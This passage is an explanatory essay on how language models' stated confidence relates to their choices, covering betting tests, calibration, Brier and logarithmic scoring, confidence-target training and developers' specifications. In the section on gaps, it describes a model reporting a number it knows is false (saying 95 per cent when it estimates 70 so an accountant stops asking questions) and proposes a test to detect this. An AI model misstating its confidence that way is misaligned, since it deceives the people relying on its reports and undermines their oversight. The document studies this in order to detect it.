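The largest penalty in Wang and colleagues' experiment, 100 points, has a break-even credence of 100/101, or about 0.990. Models with credences of 0.995, 0.999 and 1 should all answer at that penalty, so the experiment couldn't have distinguished between them. The cut-off of about 0.994 in the *I-CALM* experiment is also too low to distinguish 0.999 from 1. Wang and colleagues' models mostly ignored the penalty, so their willingness to answer doesn't establish even a credence of 0.99.

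Kumaran's test doesn't give a numerical value for a model's credence, because it stated no penalty for wrong answers. A model might have stood by an answer with a credence of only 0.6.

Counting mistakes has a similar limit. A model that was wrong once in every 1,000 answers it rated at 100 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting 3,000 of them right in a row. So we would need about 3,000 such answers without a mistake to be reasonably sure that the error rate was below one in 1,000. Gemma 4 rated 292 answers at 100, and even if all of them had been right, we could only have been reasonably sure that its error rate on such answers was below about 1 per cent.

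Larger penalties for wrong answers would raise the lower bound we can put on a model's credence, but never to one. As with the dart, a choice between two free tickets might tell us more. We could offer the model one ticket that pays a point if Canberra is the capital of Australia and another that pays a point either way. If the model consistently prefers the second ticket, and the order and wording of the offer don't explain why, it probably still allows for the possibility that its answer is wrong. If it has no preference, it may have left that possibility out, or it may have considered it and not thought it worth guarding against.

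## How a model's stated confidence should relate to its actions

Suppose a model helps an accountant check invoices and says it is 95 per cent sure that a certain invoice is a duplicate. In separate conversations, with the same documents, we offer it bets on that answer. It accepts only bets that would break even at a probability below about 70 per cent, so it acts as if it were about 70 per cent sure rather than 95.

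### What should change

On one view, a model's stated confidence should be the probability that explains its choices, so a model that acts as if something is 70% likely should say 70%. People often ask for a probability because they want to know why a model did something. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that doesn't ask a patient enough follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be trying not to burden the patient. These problems need different fixes, and the agent's stated probability helps a developer tell them apart only if the agent acted on it.

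A model's choices may be worse than its estimates. To justify its choices when the penalty for a mistake was 100 points, GPT-5-nano would have had to report about 99 per cent confidence. It reported about 50 per cent, which was already too high. Some models' stated confidence may already follow their choices more than their accuracy, since Kumaran found that it predicted whether a model would stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

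Another view is that a model's stated confidence should match how often it is right, regardless of how the model acts. To check this, we would take all the invoices that the model rated 95 per cent likely to be duplicates and count how many are. If only 70 in every 100 are, the model should say 70 per cent. An accountant deciding whether to pay an invoice needs to know how often invoices like it are duplicates, not what the model would bet.

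A model's stated confidence needs to be more than accurate on average. If 70 per cent of all invoices were duplicates, a model could report 70 per cent confidence that each one was a duplicate and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its reports to decide which invoices to check. And if accurate reports don't guide the model's actions, an accountant can't use them to predict what it will do with unsupervised access to the payment system.

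The remaining view is that the model should report its confidence honestly, and the accountant or a simple program should compare that number with the break-even credence to decide whether to cancel the payment. The model's reluctance to bet would then no longer matter. This division of labour is sensible because the model has read the documents and the accountant knows what would happen if a supplier went unpaid. Similarly, a weather forecaster gives the chance of a flood, and the mayor decides whether to evacuate.

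An outside rule can help even when a model's confidence reports are imperfect, as it did when Wang and colleagues applied one to models' stated confidence. But it can't make up for very bad reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash was so overconfident on the hardest test that it still lost heavily under the rule. An outside rule is also hard to apply to an agent that makes hundreds of small decisions during a task, because nobody has worked out how bad a mistake in each one would be.

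The three views give the invoice model different advice:

| Invoices rated at 95% | Reports should explain choices | Reports should track the truth | An outside rule should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% are duplicates | Say 70 | Keep saying 95 | Keep saying 95, and let the rule use that number |
| 70% are duplicates | Say 70 | Say 70 | Say 95 if that is the honest estimate, and have the rule treat it as 70 |

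The accountant asked about the invoice, so the model's stated confidence should depend on how likely the invoice is to be a duplicate. If an accurate number doesn't fit the model's choices, we should change the choices, either by training the model or by taking the decision away from it. Changing the number would give the accountant worse information without improving the model's choices. Those choices are still useful evidence. If a model bets cautiously on some invoices rated at 95 and boldly on others with the same rating, its choices may reflect information that its reports leave out.

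### Gaps that are not faults

A model's words and actions often seem to disagree when nothing is wrong with either, most commonly because mistakes in one direction do more harm than mistakes in the other. If cancelling a genuine invoice does 50 times as much harm as cancelling a duplicate does good, the break-even credence is 50/51, or about 98 per cent. A model that is 95 per cent sure an invoice is a duplicate should therefore not cancel it.

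Actions that are hard to undo call for more caution than the break-even formula suggests, because the formula compares only acting now with never acting. Suppose that cancelling a duplicate invoice gains 1 point and cancelling a genuine one loses 10. If a model is 95 per cent confident that an invoice is a duplicate, cancelling it has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 points, which is better than doing nothing. But if the model can phone the supplier first, which loses 0.1 points, and cancel only if the invoice is a duplicate, the expected value is 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 points, so it should phone. If a wrongly cancelled payment were easy to restore, so that the mistake lost only 1 point, cancelling at once would be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 points, which is better than phoning first.

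A model may also lack permission to act on its beliefs. If only the accountant may cancel payments, the model should leave them alone even when it is 99.9 per cent sure that one should be cancelled, so we cannot infer its confidence from its refusal.

Instructions can also set how confident a model must be before it acts. If a model is told to flag only the invoices it is at least 98 per cent sure about, it should not flag any it is less sure about. When told to make its best guess, it may answer even if it is only 20 per cent confident.

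In each of these cases, the model could explain the gap truthfully in a sentence, such as "I'm 95 per cent sure, but I'm not allowed to cancel payments." Other gaps have no such excuse:

- The model ignores the stakes. It makes the same decision whether a mistake would cost a pound or a year's revenue, although its reports may be perfectly accurate.
- It inflates its reports. It says 95 when its evidence supports only 70, perhaps because its training favoured confident answers.
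- It reports a number it has reason to think is false. It estimates 70 but says 95 because the accountant will then stop asking questions.

An inflated confidence report and a knowingly false one can contain the same number and mislead the accountant equally. Only in the second case did the model have a better estimate and give a different number for some other purpose. The two cases need different remedies, because practice at estimating won't help a model that already estimates well.

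### Varying only the payoffs

We can separate many of these cases by keeping the question and the evidence fixed and changing only what the model stands to win or lose. Suppose several models all state 95 per cent confidence that the invoice is a duplicate. In separate conversations, we offer each model four bets that win 1 point if the invoice is a duplicate and lose different amounts if it is genuine. We also offer a bet *against* the answer, which wins 4 points if the invoice is genuine and loses 1 if it is a duplicate. This bet breaks even at a credence of 0.2 that the invoice is genuine, so a model should take it only if its credence is at least that high.

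| Model | Lose 1 (0.5) | Lose 3 (0.75) | Lose 9 (0.9) | Lose 99 (0.99) | Bet against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on 95% | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Acts on 70% | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Acts on 95% but dislikes losses above 1 point | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Ignores the stakes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
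| Believes it may not bet | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The bet against the answer is meant to distinguish doubt from caution. A model that is really only 70 per cent confident has, by its own estimate, a 30 per cent chance of winning 4 points, which is well worth the risk of losing 1. A model that is 95 per cent confident but avoids large losses has no reason to take the bet.

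The wording should stay the same from one bet to the next, at least for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a model's decisions under two of their three wordings could predict its decisions under the third. The predictions were nearly as good as possible for the most capable models but much less accurate for weaker ones, whose response to a change of wording could therefore be mistaken for a response to the stakes.

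These bets can't show whether a model is overconfident, so we still have to count how many of the invoices it rated at 95 turn out to be duplicates.

Knowingly false reports are harder to catch, because a model that is lying can place the same bets as one that has merely learned to report high numbers. To detect them, we can vary the consequences of the report. In one conversation, we tell the model that the payment system will act automatically on any confidence above 90 per cent. In another, we say that the number is only for the records. The invoice is equally likely to be a duplicate in both. If the model reports 95 per cent in the first conversation and 70 in the second, but bets as if its confidence were 70 in both, its report is responding to something other than the evidence. This test would miss a model that also adjusted its bets to match its reports.

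### Scoring a report like a bet

Training a model with a proper scoring rule can improve the accuracy with which its stated confidence reflects its actual credence, because the rule rewards it for reporting that credence.

The Brier score is the simplest example. Let *c* be the model's credence in its answer and *q* the number it reports. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

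*c*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *c*)*q*² = (*q* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*)

The model's report doesn't affect *c*(1 − *c*). The other term, (*q* − *c*)², is zero if the model reports its credence and positive otherwise. With a credence of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.2725 for reporting 0.95.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with a reward of 1 point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty. If the model honestly reports a chance *c* of being right, it earns *c* − *c*(1 − *c*), or *c*², on average, so a better answer always has a higher expected reward. Giving an obviously wrong answer with a reported confidence of zero avoids any penalty but earns nothing.

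This reward also connects reports with bets. Let *a* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward simplifies to 2*qa* − *q*². Suppose there is a tiny bet for every break-even credence *t* between 0 and 1. Each bet wins in proportion to 1 − *t* if the answer is right and loses in proportion to *t* if it is wrong. Someone who accepts every bet with *t* up to *q* gets a total of *qa* − *q*²/2, which is half the reward. He, He and colleagues (2026) prove this equivalence in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. Under this reward, saying "95 per cent" amounts to accepting every bet with a break-even credence up to 0.95, including the ones between 0.7 and 0.95 that the invoice model refused.

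Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. They grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Training that rewarded only right answers left a gap of 37 percentage points. Adding the Brier penalty cut the gap to 3 points and lowered accuracy only from 63 to 62 per cent. On six other sets of questions, the penalty cut the gap from 46 points to 21, which still left the model far from calibrated.

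The *logarithmic score* treats false certainty much more harshly. Its penalty is −ln *q* if the answer is right and −ln(1 − *q*) if it is wrong. The expected penalty is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where *c*/*q* = (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*), and so where *q* = *c*. This rule therefore also rewards a model for reporting its credence. But the two rules differ greatly near 1:

| Reported confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
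|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | Infinite |

If a model's credence is even slightly below one, reporting 1 has an infinite expected penalty under the logarithmic score, but such rounding adds very little to the expected penalty under the Brier score.

The logarithmic score still doesn't distinguish a thinker who has ruled out being wrong from one who merely gives it probability zero. If we count zero times infinity as zero, as mathematicians usually do here, Nora gets the best expected score by reporting 1 for her coin landing tails, although she would receive an infinite penalty in a case she hasn't ruled out.

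In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained models with the logarithmic score, which they describe as a betting game where more confidence means a larger bet. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning certainty. The score's penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite, which a computer can't use, so the researchers treated a 0 as a probability very slightly above 0 and a 10 as one very slightly below 1. Without that adjustment, a model with a credence of 0.99 should have chosen 9, because choosing 10 would have risked an infinite loss.

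They trained only the confidence ratings, not the answers. This avoids a problem because, as Damani and colleagues point out, a logarithmic penalty can make a wrong answer score higher than the model's best answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the model reports 50% confidence, its expected score is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19 points. It would score 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

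With this method, Llama 3 8B's gap between confidence and accuracy on trivia questions fell from 35 percentage points to 2, and its accuracy stayed at 63 per cent. On medical exam questions that it hadn't trained on, the gap fell from 45 points to 11. On common-sense questions, the gap didn't shrink.

### Training the decision itself

Neither method rewards a model for acting on the confidence it reports. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing the decision directly. The prompt would tell a model to answer only if its confidence is above a target *t*, and explain that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent. Answering and saying "I don't know" therefore have the same expected score when the model's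 credence equals *t*.

We can test a model's calibration without asking it to state a number. We set a target, such as 90 per cent, then check whether the model answers when it is likely enough to be right and whether at least 90 per cent of the answers it gives are right. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that ordinary tests teach models to guess. Of the ten popular evaluations it examined, only one gave even partial credit for admitting ignorance. Ideally, the penalty for a mistake would reflect the harm it would do, but the paper considers this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A confidence target in the prompt at least specifies how careful the model should be.

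An earlier attempt to train one model to follow different targets failed, and He and colleagues trace the failure to a step in a common training method. The method samples several responses to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of the rewards' spread. Suppose half the responses are wrong and half are abstentions, which earn 0. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so wrong answers get −1 and abstentions get +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the division cancels the larger penalty and both results stay the same.

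He and colleagues left out the division. They found that very large penalties could then outweigh the rest of the training, so they gradually reduced the rewards for high targets without changing the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile.

The smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, abstained from about 19 per cent of questions when the target was 10 per cent and from 49 per cent when the target was 90 per cent. The accuracy of its answers rose from 68 to 81 per cent. The model had clearly learned to respond to the target, but its accuracy was well short of 90 per cent. It did worst on questions about obscure facts.

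He and colleagues also compared this method with an outside rule. They took models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward and discarded any answer whose stated confidence was below the target. The score gave credit for right answers and penalized mistakes more heavily at higher targets. With all the questions pooled, the model that made its own decisions scored higher than the outside rule at the larger of two sizes (0.261 to 0.236) but lower at the smaller size (0.214 to 0.235). At the larger size, the two methods made similar numbers of mistakes when they answered the same share of the questions. So there is no strong reason yet to think a model must apply the rule itself.

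The outside rule was handicapped because the models it relied on reported their confidence only in steps of ten percentage points. Only a report of 100 per cent would meet a target of either 91 or 99 per cent, so a user who needs to be 99 per cent sure would get no more protection than one who needs to be 91 per cent sure.

These methods are also untested at the very high confidence targets where credence one would matter most. He et al. trained with targets up to 90 per cent and tested up to 95. At a target of 99.9 per cent, Kalai et al.'s scheme would deduct 999 points for a mistake, and a model would need to recognise answers that have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong.

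### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published rules are more general than any scoring rule. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the company's guidance on model behaviour around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

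Those two requests can conflict. If a model is 95 per cent sure of its answers but right only 70 per cent of the time, it can report its confidence accurately and still be poorly calibrated. Greater honesty won't fix this. The model needs better estimates, or someone has to tell it how often it has been wrong. OpenAI's wording also covers what the model does, so a model that says it is 95 per cent sure and then holds back should be truthful about why.

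Principles like these don't specify how sure a model must be before it states something flatly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. For uncertainty, the difficult cases are those where the model doesn't know what the user will do with the answer.

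### Being certain on someone else's behalf

The parent who said a salad had no nuts could speak up when the other parent suggested packing it for preschool. A model usually can't, because the user may close the conversation, copy the answer into a message, and make a decision the next day with far more at stake than the question suggested.

A model may state something without hedging when it is sure enough for the uses it can reasonably expect. If someone asks when a museum opens, and the museum's website lists ten o'clock, the model can say "It opens at ten." Most people who ask want to plan a visit, and a small chance of error won't matter much to them. If the user then says they are about to book a non-refundable trip for 200 people, the model should be ready to check the opening time again.

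When a model can easily foresee a serious use of its answer, it should say what the answer is based on. If a parent asks whether a salad contains nuts, "The ingredients on the shop's website don't include nuts, but I can't see the packet" is more useful than "No" or "I'm 98 per cent sure." It tells the parent what to check, and the model doesn't have to guess who will eat the salad.

Like Nora, a model can state that the probability of her coin landing tails is one, because the description of the tosses determines that probability. It should almost never state that its own probability of being right is one, because no number of correct answers could show that its error rate is zero.

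In the strict sense, a model may say it is certain only if it has ruled out every way of being wrong, so it can't say it is certain about the coin landing tails. In everyday speech, "certain" often means only that there is no doubt worth worrying about, and a model may use the word that way when the user's purpose is clear. But the model is then judging which doubts matter to the user, and it may not know what the user would lose if it is wrong.

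If a model states its confidence as a number, the user can judge whether the answer is reliable enough to act on. At 99.9 per cent, it is reliable enough if the user would lose no more than 999 times as much by being wrong as they would gain by being right. Someone who could lose £1 million can calculate an expected loss of £1,000 and decide whether a second opinion is worth paying for. If the model rounds its confidence up to 100 per cent, the same calculation gives an expected loss of zero, however much the user could lose.
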